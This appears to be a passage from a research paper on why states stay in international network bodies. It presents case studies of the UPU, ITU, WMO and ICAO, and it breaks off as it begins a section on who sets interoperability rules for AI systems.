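The UPU seems at first to contradict Lipscy's prediction that an organisation can resist change when its members have few alternatives. It has no rival, but it rewrote a central rule eleven months after the United States gave notice to leave.

The longer history fits the theory better. American complaints had achieved little since the 1980s, when the UPU and its members' postal services faced much less competition. By 2018 a seller could send goods abroad by express carrier, or ship them in bulk and mail them inside the destination country. USPS could also make separate agreements with the few foreign postal services that sent it most of its mail from abroad. The United States therefore had a better alternative than it did under Reagan.

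The terms of the deal match what the bargaining model predicts. Fifty-seven members had voted to let every country set its own rates immediately, but most of them had to accept the slower phase-in, while the United States got the early start. Although the deal used a neutral threshold of 75,000 tonnes, the concession went to the member that had threatened to leave.

Two facts weaken this reading. First, the members had already agreed in 2016 to raise packet rates and to bring China's group up to the level of the richest countries by 2021, so the notice made the increase larger and earlier but did not start the reform. Second, the concession cost little for most of the members that granted it, because their mail to the United States was light enough to be exempt or they received more packets than they sent. Much of the cost fell on China and a few other large exporters, and 78 members had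 just voted against a change that would have cost them more. A reform that hurt most of the membership might have failed even under the same threat.

### What happened to the mail after 2020

The volume of foreign mail reaching the United States fell sharply. The figures in the table come from GAO and include parcels and express items. The last column shows revenue per item.

| Fiscal year | Inbound items | Inbound revenue | Revenue per item |
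|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 659 million | $966 million | $1.47 |
| 2019 | 578 million | $1,145 million | $1.98 |
| 2020 | 497 million | $1,113 million | $2.24 |
| 2021 | 214 million | $869 million | $4.06 |
| 2022 | 171 million | $677 million | $3.97 |

USPS officials told GAO that the new rates were the main cause of the fall in volume. This is difficult to prove because, a few months before the rates took effect in July 2020, the pandemic had led airlines to cut the passenger flights that carry most international mail. The new customs data law also made it harder to post goods. But the timing supports the officials' view. Volume fell by 14 percent in fiscal year 2020, which ended in September and included about six months of the pandemic. It fell by 57 percent the next year, the first full year of the new rates.

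A 2023 report by the USPS inspector general, summarised in Postal Times' *The International Package Market*, found that much of the lost traffic was now entering the United States as bulk cargo and being posted there as domestic mail. In 2020, PARCEL had already noted that American firms were competing for this business from Chinese sellers. As at INTELSAT, the members stayed in the organisation while traffic moved elsewhere.

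USPS's surplus on inbound and outbound international mail fell from about $710 million in fiscal year 2017 to $411 million in 2022 despite higher rates, though officials said that revenue would have fallen further without them. Other countries had also raised their charges for American packets, and many American exporters switched to express companies or other services. Outbound volume fell from about 344 million items to 184 million. Some American shops did gain. One told GAO that a $15 counterfeit without tracking was no longer cheap enough to tempt buyers away from its $20 original.

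The union kept the approach that came out of the dispute. At their 2021 congress in Abidjan, members included self-declared packet rates in the payment system for 2022–2025. Where a country did not declare its own packet rates, the maximum would rise by 10 percent a year. Members also agreed that by 2025 the minimum and maximum rates for ordinary letters would be the same for all groups of countries.

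### August 2025: a member that stayed and changed its own rules

Under the "de minimis" exemption, the United States had for years charged no duty on packages worth less than $800. An executive order of 30 July 2025 ended the exemption worldwide from 29 August. The order made airlines and other carriers, or firms approved by American customs, responsible for collecting duty on every packet of goods. Airlines were unwilling or unable to do it, and foreign posts had no link to the approved firms.

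The UPU reported that traffic from its members to the United States on 29 August was 81 percent lower than a week earlier, and 88 postal operators said they had suspended some or all services to the country. The union offered a system to help postal operators meet the American requirements, and in October it released a full version to all of them. Traffic had recovered only slightly by 3 October, when the UPU reported that it was 70.7 percent below its level in the week before the change. Fortune (2025) described the weeks between as confused.

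The one-day fall was larger than the 74 percent decline between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, although a single day's figure is a much rougher measure. The United States was a full member throughout, but UPU rules leave customs duties to each government, so it could halt much of the traffic without breaking a postal rule. Continued membership is therefore weak evidence that the network is working.

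A government that wants fewer cheap foreign packets can now raise its postal rates within the union's limits, tax the goods at the border, or both, without leaving the union. It therefore has less reason to give notice than the Trump administration had in 2018, when the union's rules fixed the price the administration wanted to change.

The 2025 suspensions suggest roughly what an unprepared exit might have done in 2019. Posts stopped sending goods because they lacked a working arrangement for one step, collecting duty. A departing member would also have had to replace arrangements for payment and customs data. But the other members had a year to find a compromise in 2018–2019, whereas in 2025 they had only thirty days and no vote.

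## Case study: the International Telecommunication Union and the radio spectrum

The ITU looks harder to leave than the UPU. Its register of frequencies gives satellites a claim to protection from interference, and only member governments can make entries in it. But five of the seven great powers refused to sign an ITU telecommunication treaty in 2012, and their telephone service continued as before. Governments can therefore do without some of the ITU's functions much more easily than others.

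### How a satellite gets its protection

Satellites in geostationary orbit can interfere with each other's signals even when they are far apart. Two satellites separated by two degrees are almost 1,500 km apart, but a dish on the ground pointed at one also picks up some of the other's signal. If both use the same frequency, reception suffers. The Radio Regulations, a treaty that ITU members revise every three or four years, set out how governments resolve this problem in advance.

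Suppose a Brazilian company wants to put a television satellite at 70 degrees west.

1. **National filing.** The company can't apply to the ITU itself. Brazil's regulator sends the union the orbital position, frequencies, power and coverage area. The date of receipt fixes Brazil's place in the queue and gives it seven years to start using the frequencies.
2. **Publication.** The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks that the treaty allows this use of the band. It then works out whose networks the satellite could affect and publishes the filing. One test is whether the new signal would raise the noise in another network's receiver by more than 6 percent. Engineers express this noise as a temperature, so for a receiver at 150 kelvin the threshold is 9 kelvin. In the busiest bands the bureau mostly looks for networks within a few degrees. Governments have four months to respond.
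3. **Coordination.** Brazil negotiates with each affected government, usually with the operators' engineers in the room. They may agree on lower power, a narrower beam or a division of the frequencies. The talks can take years.
4. **Entry in the register.** Brazil notifies the bureau of the final details, and the bureau records them in the Master International Frequency Register. Brazil must also show that a satellite able to use the frequencies has stayed in position for 90 days. If one government still hasn't agreed, Brazil can get an entry anyway, but it must stop any harmful interference to that government's network.
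5. **The claim.** Other members must now take the satellite into account when they assign frequencies. If one of them causes harmful interference, Brazil complains to that government. If that fails, it can go to the bureau and then to the Radio Regulations Board, which has twelve elected members.

The ITU's Radio Regulations Board can find that a government is breaking the rules and publish its finding, but it can't fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. In 2024 it called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites. It also asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for the Starlink satellite network, to stop Starlink terminals from working in Iran without Iranian permission, but Iranians went on using them. An entry in the ITU's frequency register is useful mainly because most governments respect entries most of the time.

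### What a state outside the union would lose

Suppose the United States has left the ITU and plans to launch a satellite in 2032. Brazil files for a neighbouring position in 2028. The bureau finds no American filing to protect, so Brazil coordinates with everybody else and gets its entry in the ITU's register. When the American satellite arrives, only Brazil has a recognised claim.

The departure would matter much less for a satellite already in orbit. A Brazilian satellite next to a working American one would suffer interference too, so Brazil's engineers would want an agreement whatever the register contained. Leaving the ITU therefore does most harm to planned satellites, and operators have to raise money on the strength of those plans.

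| What members have | What a state that left could expect |
|---|---|
| The right to file and to claim protection | Lost, though its companies might file through another country |
| A reserved orbital position in certain bands | No longer guaranteed |
| A vote on the Radio Regulations | Lost |
| Neighbours' cooperation | No longer owed under the union's rules, but likely where interference runs both ways |
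| Agreements with neighbours about stations near the border | Kept, unless they depend on ITU membership |
| Control of radio use at home | Kept |
| Published technical standards | Kept |

SpaceX, the American company that owns Starlink, has made some of its ITU filings through Norway, and a large company could do the same if the United States left the ITU. But the host government would be responsible for the satellites and would probably want a say in how the company ran them. The Pentagon could hardly rely on that arrangement for its own satellites.

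A country can transmit radio signals without anybody's permission. China launched its first satellite in April 1970, two years before the government in Beijing took China's seat at the ITU, and the satellite broadcast a patriotic song to the world. That proves little about modern systems, which share crowded bands with thousands of others. Transmitting also gives a government leverage. If its television satellite suffers interference, it can cause some in return, but the owner of a radio telescope can't, because the telescope only receives signals.

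Bilateral deals would be easier for a geostationary satellite, which has a limited number of neighbours, than for a low-orbit constellation, which passes over almost every country and so has far more possible objectors. American companies operate most of the world's active satellites, and most of those are in low orbit. The United States would have great bargaining power over smaller countries, which want its satellites to stay off their frequencies, but it also has the most satellites to protect. The postal example, in which a large state needs only a dozen deals, therefore applies poorly here.

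### The threat at Nairobi in 1982

The ITU's members met in Nairobi in autumn 1982 for a plenipotentiary conference, the meeting that elects the union's leaders and can amend its founding treaty. Israel had invaded Lebanon that June, and Arab states and their supporters proposed excluding Israel from the conference and all other ITU meetings. Members had already excluded South Africa in the same way.

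On 16 October Secretary of State George Shultz warned that the United States would stop participating in the UN General Assembly and funding it if members excluded Israel. He took the same position on the specialised agencies. The warning was believable because three weeks earlier, delegates at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had rejected Israel's credentials, and the Americans had walked out and suspended their participation.

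The United States stayed in the ITU after the conference dropped the exclusion, by 61 votes to 57 on most accounts, and instead criticised Israel's conduct in a resolution.

Shultz's warning was about participation and money, although people often describe it as a threat to leave the ITU. At the IAEA, the United States remained a member throughout and returned to meetings in 1983. If the vote in Nairobi had gone the other way, the United States would most likely have stopped attending meetings and paying dues, at least at first. It would still have been a party to the treaty and its filings would still have counted, so it could have carried out its warning without giving up the register.

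American officials considered leaving the union entirely. In a 1983 report to Congress on long-range goals, the telecommunications agency NTIA examined alternatives to the union. It saw no good substitute in the near term and favoured staying and preparing better for conferences. This fits lock-in, because the United States was unhappy with an organisation in which each country has one vote, but its officials found no alternative they liked.

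It is hard to say how much the American warning mattered. The margin was four votes, so two delegations changing sides would have tied the vote, and a superpower's threat could easily have swayed that many. But some governments may also have opposed the exclusion because they thought it unlawful or feared they might be next.

### How members dissent and stay

ITU members can refuse a rule without leaving, for example by attaching a declaration when they sign the results of a conference. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. Colombia and others repeated the claim in declarations at ITU conferences, and the United States and its allies rejected it in declarations of their own. Neither side had to give way, and no country moved its satellites. The equatorial countries and other developing states did gain from a plan that members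 adopted in 1988, which reserved at least one orbital position for every country in certain bands, whether or not it had a satellite to put there.

Footnotes are a more precise tool. The Radio Regulations contain a table that allocates each band to one or more uses, and hundreds of footnotes list countries where different rules apply. At the 2023 radio conference, Brazil and Mexico joined a footnote that identifies part of the 6 GHz band for mobile phone networks. The United States had opened the same frequencies to Wi-Fi in 2020 and could continue to use them that way. Brazil and the United States don't need the same rule because Wi-Fi and phone signals at those frequencies don't travel far. Footnotes are much less useful for a satellite whose signal covers half a continent.

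Governments can also take a dispute outside the ITU. When Europe planned its Galileo navigation satellites, the Pentagon objected that one of the signals would overlap with a new military GPS signal, and that American forces could not jam one without harming the other. The United States and the European Union settled the dispute in a bilateral agreement in 2004.

Lastly, a member can refuse to sign.

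### Dubai, 2012

The dispute at Dubai was over the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a separate treaty from the Radio Regulations. The ITRs cover how countries exchange international telephone and data traffic and pay one another for it. The version that members met to revise in December 2012 dated from 1988, when most telephone companies were state monopolies.

The quarrel was mostly about the Internet. Before the conference, Ambassador Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, said in a statement published by Converge Digest that the United States would not support broadening the treaty in ways that could help governments censor content. During the conference, Russia, China and several Arab states circulated but soon withdrew a text that would have given governments equal rights to manage the Internet, including its names and addresses. The final treaty left out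 most of what the Americans had feared, but it had new articles on network security and spam, which some governments thought could justify inspecting messages. Delegates also adopted a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the growth of the Internet.

Near the end, the African group and Iran pressed for a sentence in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services. Members approved it by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. Kramer then announced that the United States would not sign.

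| | Delegations | Great powers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Signed on 14 December 2012 | 89 | China, Russia |
| Did not sign that day | 55 | United States, United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan |

Sixty-two percent of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the 2012 revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations did so. The revision took effect in 2015 for the countries that had accepted it. The others still apply the 1988 text. Dealings between a country that accepted the revision and one that didn't are governed by the 1988 text if both are parties to that text.

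Here the members split between two rules and traffic kept moving, whereas in the coordination game, states that choose different rules get nothing. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that some members were untroubled by the split. A survey of operators in their region had found none that used the treaty, and they said that most operators worldwide rely on commercial contracts. Other members disagreed, citing their own survey, which found that operators refer to the treaty in their contracts. Some of these members had also written its rules into national law.

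Both surveys could be right about their own regions. Even so, companies can evidently connect calls and data across the divide, so the network no longer depends on the ITRs. Governments could reject them with little harm to themselves, and five great powers did. Their refusal is poor evidence of how they would treat a rule they disliked but needed. Nobody has tried running two versions of the Radio Regulations, and some members of the expert group cited that treaty's single text as the model for the ITRs.

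### Why the Internet is not the ITU's business

Engineers funded by the US government developed the Internet's basic protocols in the 1970s, outside the ITU. Telephone companies and many governments expected these protocols to be replaced by a set that the ITU and another standards body had worked on, but by the mid-1990s the Internet's had become dominant. They now come mainly from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and networks adopt them voluntarily. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) points out that anyone can take part in the IETF and use its standards free of charge. The Internet Society is an advocacy group with close ties to the IETF, but these points are not disputed.

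Internet names and addresses are different because somebody has to keep a single list of who holds each one. If two companies owned the same domain name, users could not tell which site they would reach. In 1997 the ITU's secretariat backed a plan to run new domain names from Geneva. The US government objected, and the next year it turned to a new Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which worked under a contract with the Commerce Department.

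Other governments complained that one country had a hold over a worldwide system, and they argued about it at two UN summits, in 2003 and 2005. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* describes the debate as intense. The summits produced a discussion forum but transferred nothing to the ITU. In 2016 the United States let its contract with ICANN expire and left supervision to a community of companies, engineers, governments and user groups. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that this removed the charge that Washington controlled the Internet. She managed the handover for the US government, so she is not a neutral source, but ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector and works with the union.

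The Internet shows that a worldwide network can keep a common register without an intergovernmental body. Its domain name register needs uniqueness as much as the frequency register does, but ICANN manages it and governments only advise ICANN, so they cannot leave it as they can leave the ITU. A government could set up its own list of names, but that would cut its citizens off from part of the Internet, so governments are locked in to the common register even though they are not members of ICANN.

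The ITU has probably been calmer in part because its members cannot decide by majority vote how the Internet's addresses work. The United States would have had far more reason to leave if they could.

### Doha, November 2026

The union's most recent plenipotentiary conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American Secretary-General, won a second term unopposed, with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the conference's Final Acts.

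That is 88 percent of those present, compared with 62 percent in Dubai, but the two figures measure different things. The Final Acts of a plenipotentiary conference consist largely of resolutions about the union's own work, and the Internet Society had expected no changes to the founding treaties this time. The 21 delegations that did not sign were not necessarily protesting, since some may have gone home early or lacked the authority to sign.

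Members argued again about the International Telecommunication Regulations. The ITU's expert group had reported in March that it could not agree on a way forward. Some members wanted to suspend the talks and others wanted a new treaty conference.

The United States tried to keep the union's work narrow. In the United States' *Final Observations for the 6th Meeting of the EG-ITRs* (2026), officials stressed the lack of consensus and asked what the group's six meetings had cost. They counted 49 papers over the first five meetings, including 21 from a single non-government member and 23 on procedure. For Doha, the United States' *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2026) asked members to leave the constitution and convention unchanged. American officials did want changes to the processing of satellite filings, which matters to satellite companies. Their later submissions, listed in ITU's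 *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), include a text on making it more transparent, predictable and efficient. According to an opinion article, CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, they also proposed barring the union from work on AI governance, regulation and ethics.

Russia, by contrast, wanted the ITRs revised. A regional group of former Soviet states to which it belongs called for a new conference to revise all or part of them. In a statement annexed to the expert group's report, the regional group complained that some countries were making technology treaties closed to outsiders and then blocking new rules at the ITU. It stressed that countries content with the 1988 text could keep it. In its *Proposal to Improve the Work of the Council Working Group*, Russia also expressed deep disappointment with the ITU council's Internet group, suggested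 a new agenda for it, and asked members to review their priorities for Internet policy.

China was less outspoken. It had submitted a paper with South Africa on how to review the ITRs, and another on new trends that might affect them. Alexander counts China and Russia among the governments that have favoured state control of the Internet over the present system, in which companies, engineers and officials share control.

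CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that African countries also filed a proposal on the review two days before the conference opened. The union did not explain in its closing announcement how members had settled any of this, and it restricted access to the provisional Final Acts. Alexander thought that open battles over the Internet were fading, which may prove right, but she was writing only halfway through the conference.

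In the elections, the United States and China both won seats on the council and the Radio Regulations Board. Members did not elect Russia to either body, and they have refused it leading positions since its invasion of Ukraine. Russia has nevertheless remained a member, though it would have good reason to leave if governments stayed in organisations mainly for influence. It still has satellites to register and frequencies to protect, which suggests that the network benefits matter to it. It has also fallen behind on its dues, so staying costs it very little.

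### Do members stay because the hard disputes are optional?

The ITU's history supports this explanation up to a point. Five great powers could reject the ITRs in 2012 because the treaty bound only those that accepted it. If a majority could have imposed the text on everyone, the United States would have had to choose between obeying rules it considered dangerous and leaving the union that registers its satellites. It has never faced that choice. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find that states are more likely to leave bodies with binding majority votes, which is consistent with this explanation.

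But optional rules cannot be the whole reason great powers stay, because radio has also produced hard disputes. Decisions about a frequency band can be worth billions of dollars to phone companies and satellite operators, and the losing side often has to accept the result. Adding its name to a footnote doesn't protect a country's satellites from other countries' interference. Great powers have still returned to radio conferences after losing arguments at earlier ones.

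Optional rules also don't give a government a reason to take part. The United States could ignore the ITRs as easily outside the union as it does now. But as a non-member it could not file for a satellite in its own name, and its proposals for Doha mostly aimed to protect the filing service and to stop the union from doing much else.

The 1982 dispute over Israel was the hardest to resolve by letting members opt out. They could not seat Israel for some countries and exclude it for others, and no reservation would have helped. The United States also came closest to leaving during this dispute. This was a single vote, and the American threat stopped short of withdrawal. Still, it suggests that a great power might leave a network body over an issue unrelated to the network if the other members give it no way to disagree and stay.

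## Case studies: weather data and civil aviation

Weather services publish much of their data for anyone to download, so a state that left the WMO could probably keep most of what it uses. Leaving ICAO would be riskier, because every country decides which foreign aircraft may enter its airspace and relies on ICAO's standards to judge them.

### How a forecast depends on foreign observations

A forecasting model starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment and calculates how it will change. Forecasters make this estimate by taking the model's forecast from a few hours earlier and correcting it with new observations.

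Suppose an earlier forecast put the air above Omsk at −20°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a weather balloon then measures −17°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The best estimate weights each figure in proportion to the square of the other's error, so the balloon gets four-fifths of the weight. The new estimate is −17.6°C, with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees. Without the balloon, the typical error would still be 2 degrees, and the wind would carry that error east over the Pacific.

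Weather observations come from ground stations, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites. About 800 stations worldwide launch radiosondes, balloon-borne instruments that radio back temperature, humidity and wind as they rise. Satellites cover the oceans and other places with few stations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 member states fund, receives 800 million observations a day. According to Dahoui, a scientist there, about 60 million quality-controlled observations are available to its main model.

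Each national weather service sends out its own observations, and every forecasting centre draws on the same shared exchange, without a central office to collect the data. Under the current version of this exchange, WIS 2.0, services post their data online, and a few shared computer systems alert subscribers and keep copies. The data are useful only if everyone's software can read them. WMO (2026) reported that in November 2026 its Infrastructure Commission approved technical regulations for WIS 2.0 and began the next phase of a standard for collecting data from observing equipment.

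### What members must share and what they may keep back

In the early 1990s some European weather services were selling data and did not want private competitors to get it free, while the United States wanted exchange to stay open. The members compromised in 1995 with Resolution 40, which divided data into two tiers. In 2021 they replaced it with a unified policy that keeps the two tiers and also covers rivers, oceans, ice, air composition and space weather.

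| | Members "shall" provide | Members "should" provide |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 40 (1995) | "Essential" data, free and unrestricted | "Additional" data, which may carry conditions |
| Unified policy (2021) | "Core" data, free and unrestricted | "Recommended" data, which may carry conditions |

The compulsory tier was fairly modest at first. WMO's *Annex I to Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* listed six-hourly reports from a basic network of ground stations, and as much other data as would help describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 km. A weather service could therefore withhold its denser local measurements or charge companies for them. Under the 2021 policy, researchers and teachers should get even the recommended data free for non-commercial work.

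"Shall" is also a weaker commitment than it sounds. According to a guide to the policy, WMO (2023), the policy in principle creates no new obligations, because the specific duties are in the WMO's technical regulations. In the resolution, WMO (2021), members acknowledged that governments that have done their utmost may choose how and to what extent they release data. They added that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained". Suspending a member that withheld data would not recover the missing observations.

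### What happens when observations go missing

In January 2015 Russia, short of money, cut its weather balloon launches from two a day to one. It had 111 balloon stations, more than any other country. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) describes how ECMWF scientists then tested the effect of the cut on forecasts. They ran the model twice over a past period when Russia was still launching two a day, once with all the Russian reports and once without those the cut would have removed. Nothing else differed between the runs, so any loss of accuracy came from the missing reports.

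For December 2013 to February 2014, errors in two-day forecasts over Russia rose by 4 to 10 percent. The forecasts were of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, which forecasters use to follow large weather systems. At longer range, the added errors moved over the Pacific and then across the northern hemisphere, where they were equivalent to losing about half a year of normal progress in forecasting. The effect was greatest in winter, when snow and ice make satellite readings of the lower atmosphere hard to use.

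ECMWF and the WMO raised the matter with the Russian weather service, and ECMWF showed it these results. Russia went back to two launches a day in April 2015. Forecasts over Russia had suffered first and most, so it had a selfish reason to restore the launches.

The United States accidentally ran a smaller version of this experiment in 2025, when its National Weather Service, short of staff, suspended or reduced weather balloon launches at around ten stations. Mass (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, found no decline in the service's accuracy scores. Its five-day rain forecasts for March were better than a year earlier. He warned that 2025 might have been easier to forecast, and that a proper test would compare forecasts for the same period with and without the balloon data. He also argued that balloons matter less than they once did, because satellites supply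 about 99 percent of the data.

That percentage reflects the number of observations, not how much each one improves a forecast. In more recent experiments covering two three-month periods in 2022–2023, ECMWF researchers withheld one class of observation at a time. In the northern hemisphere, removing nearly everything that does not come from satellites reduced forecast accuracy more than removing any of the three satellite types they tested. Even then, the remaining observations made up for most of what was missing, and the centre's machine-learning model lost only about six hours of forecast range, so its five-day forecast was roughly as accurate as its forecast for five days and six hours had been with all the observations.

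These figures are averages, and a missing balloon can matter far more on the day a storm forms. They probably also understate what a state would lose if it were cut off completely, because the researchers never removed satellite and other data together.

### Would a state that left lose the data?

The other members would have to stop publishing their data openly to cut off a former member. American agencies put their observations and global forecasts online for anyone to use, and ECMWF has made its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts open since October 2025. According to the 2021 policy, many governments have decided to release publicly funded data free because doing so helps their economies. Governments that stopped publishing to punish one state would lose that benefit, and a company or a friendly government could still pass the data on.

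If a great power left, the other members would also risk losing its observations. Data from Russia's weather balloons is hard to replace in winter, and much of the world uses American satellites.

A state that left the WMO would still lose its right to other members' core data, and members that attach conditions to recommended data could withhold that data from it. It would also lose its vote on formats and on which data count as core. These losses are fairly small for a great power. The United States, China and Russia have their own weather satellites, and the European powers share theirs through a separate treaty organisation, EUMETSAT. Satellite operators also coordinate directly with one another. Taiwan's weather service has been outside the WMO since 1972 and still runs forecasting models that use observations from around the world.

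Governments have stopped sharing weather data before. When war broke out in 1939, the belligerents stopped broadcasting their weather reports openly, and Germany became so short of data from the west that in 1943 it sent a submarine to set up an automatic station on the coast of Labrador. This shows how valuable foreign observations were before satellites. But it took a world war for states to cut them off, and they did so to enemies, not to former members of an organisation.

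Leaving the WMO would therefore cost a great power less than leaving the UPU or the ITU.

### The United States, Russia and China in the WMO since 2025

All three are still members of the WMO. Its immediate problem is a funding shortfall, and unpaid American dues are a large part of it. In October 2025 the WMO set up a task force to review its priorities, according to Reuters' *UN weather agency reviews priorities as funding falls short* (2025).

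The shortage got worse. On 30 June 2026 members owed 73.2 million Swiss francs, more than the 69.4 million the WMO had charged them for the whole year. They had paid off 16.5 million francs of old debts in the first half of 2024, but only 0.9 million in the same months of 2026. The WMO froze hiring and cut travel, and by midyear it had spent 37 percent of its budget. These figures are from a quarterly report, WMO (2026).

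In August 2025 the United States owed the WMO 30 million francs or more, about two years of dues at roughly 15 million a year. The WMO takes away a member's vote once it has been in arrears for more than two years, and 37 members had lost theirs by June. Members that still owe money for 2024 will lose their votes in January 2027, and the United States could be among them unless it has paid since.

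None of this stops countries from launching weather balloons, because each pays for its own stations and satellites. The US National Weather Service alone costs more than a billion dollars a year, many times the WMO's whole budget. But a WMO with less money does less to help weak weather services, which already have large gaps in their observations. Ingleby and colleagues counted 43 African stations reporting in July 2016, of which only ten regularly sent high-altitude readings at midday.

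Members can also share less data without leaving. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced that it would stop sharing microwave readings from its weather satellites, which forecasters use to see inside hurricanes. It dropped the plan about a month later, after forecasters protested. In 2023 China's security ministry announced that it had found hundreds of weather stations sending data abroad illegally. But China, like the United States, still runs some of the shared systems behind WIS 2.0, and its share of United Nations dues is now close to that of the United States. Russian stations have kept reporting to the exchange since Russia invaded Ukraine.

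### How aviation standards become conditions of entry

ICAO's governing Council of 36 member states adopts standards on subjects from runway markings to pilots' eyesight. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote, and a standard then takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object.

A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs, and ICAO informs the others. Governments call this "filing a difference". American controllers, for example, give pilots the air pressure in inches of mercury, although the standard unit is the hectopascal, so foreign crews learn to convert. States file thousands of differences, and most cause no more trouble than this one.

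Declining a standard costs more when it concerns certificates. Suppose a Peruvian airline wants to fly from Lima to Madrid.

1. **The route.** Peru and Spain must have agreed to allow the service. The Chicago Convention gives no general right to run scheduled flights, so governments trade these rights in separate agreements.
2. **The certificates.** Peru's aviation authority certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly, licenses the crew and approves the airline.
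3. **Recognition.** Spain must accept the aircraft's certificate and the crew's licences if Peru's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. ICAO's standards apply the same rule to the airline's approval.
4. **Refusal.** If an aircraft or a pilot falls short of the minimum, the flight needs special permission from every country it enters.

A government can therefore opt out of a safety standard whenever it likes, but its airlines may pay for it abroad.

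Countries need some way to know whether others apply the aviation rules they have on paper. Since 1999 ICAO has audited its members' aviation authorities, and it publishes a warning when it finds a "significant safety concern". In 2015, for example, its auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before approving them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating that December. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017 after Thailand had re-examined its airlines, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

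Governments with valuable airports restricted airlines using ICAO's findings; ICAO itself grounded none. Some governments also make their own findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges foreign authorities against ICAO's standards and lowered Mexico's rating from 2021 to 2023, during which Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States. Thailand and Mexico were ICAO members throughout, but their access to large markets depended on satisfying the governments there that they met the standards.

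### Can airlines fly from a country outside ICAO?

Airlines from countries outside ICAO can fly abroad if other governments want them to. Aeroflot began flying between Moscow and New York in 1968 under an agreement between the two governments, two years before the Soviet Union joined ICAO. Taiwan has been outside ICAO since 1971, and its airlines serve Europe, North America and most of Asia. ICAO does not audit Taiwan, but the FAA gives it the top safety rating. Taiwanese officials complain that they get new standards late and secondhand, which is a real disadvantage but a much smaller one than losing foreign routes.

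If the United States left ICAO, it would already have a substitute in its "open skies" agreements with more than 130 partners. These usually commit each side to recognise the other's certificates if they meet the convention's minimum standards. Those clauses would not lapse automatically, so although partners might want to renegotiate them, American airlines would not immediately lose permission to land.

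### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States closed their airspace to Russian airlines. Sanctions also required foreign owners to take back several hundred aircraft that Russian airlines had leased. Many were on Bermuda's register, and Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer be sure they were safe. Russia kept the aircraft and put them on its own register, although the Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be on two registers at once.

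ICAO issued a safety warning about Russia that year. Russian media reported that China would not admit aircraft unless Russia could show that the foreign registers had released them. China had not joined the sanctions and wanted the flights, so its refusal is stronger evidence that recognition matters than a ban by one of Russia's opponents would be.

Russia also lost influence. In October 2022 it stood for re-election to the Council in the group of seats for the most important aviation states, but received only 80 of the 86 votes it needed. It failed again in September 2025. That May, the Council had found Russia in breach of the convention over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice, as the convention allows.

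Russia has stayed in ICAO despite losing influence there, as it has at the ITU. Its airlines still fly to Turkey, the Gulf states, Central Asia and China, and those countries must recognise its certificates as long as it is a member and meets the standards. Russia also used the 2025 assembly to ask for relief from sanctions on aircraft parts. But its decision to stay does not show that leaving would be ruinous, because membership is a small burden and its remaining partners would probably have kept the flights going under bilateral agreements.

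### Shared data and recognised certificates compared

The two bodies do about equally well on only one of the four conditions that make leaving costly.

| Condition | Weather data | Aviation certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows with membership | Yes, though satellites reduce what each extra station adds | Yes, each country that recognises a certificate is another possible destination |
| Members can shut a leaver out | Hardly, since much of the data is public | Yes, at each border, though ICAO itself cannot do it |
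| Bilateral deals are a poor substitute | No for states with satellites; more so for others | Partly; route agreements often include recognition, but long flights cross many countries |
| Breaking the rules gains little | Not always, since a state can save money on balloons and use everyone else's data | Mostly, because foreign governments can inspect aircraft and refuse entry |

The last row suggests that the WMO's main problem is free riding, which leaving would not reduce. A government that wants to save money can launch fewer balloons and remain a member, as Russia did in 2015. Mexico and Brazil made similar cuts over the following year, although Brazil soon reversed most of its own.

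Exclusion is a more credible threat in aviation because it can benefit the country that imposes it. When Japan keeps out an airline that nobody has checked properly, it protects its own passengers and the people under the flight path. A weather service that withholds data from a former member gains nothing and may lose observations in return.

This does more to protect the system from careless members than to keep a careful great power from leaving. If the United States left ICAO but the FAA kept applying the same standards, Japan would have no safety reason to turn away American aircraft, and many Japanese travellers would want the flights. The risk of being turned away would grow slowly, as ICAO changed its standards without an American vote. The FAA would have to either follow rules it had not helped to write or explain to each partner why its own were as good.

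## Present practice: who supplies interoperability in AI

Governments run weather services and license airlines, so they set the common rules for both through intergovernmental bodies. In AI, companies run most of the services, and companies and open-source foundations write most of the rules for connecting those services. A country's AI systems can therefore work with foreign ones whether or not its government belongs to any international AI body.

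### What has to work together

Some of the rules in the table concern agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and use tools to carry it out.

| What has to work together | Who sets the rules now |
|---|---|
| Models and outside tools | Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source project |
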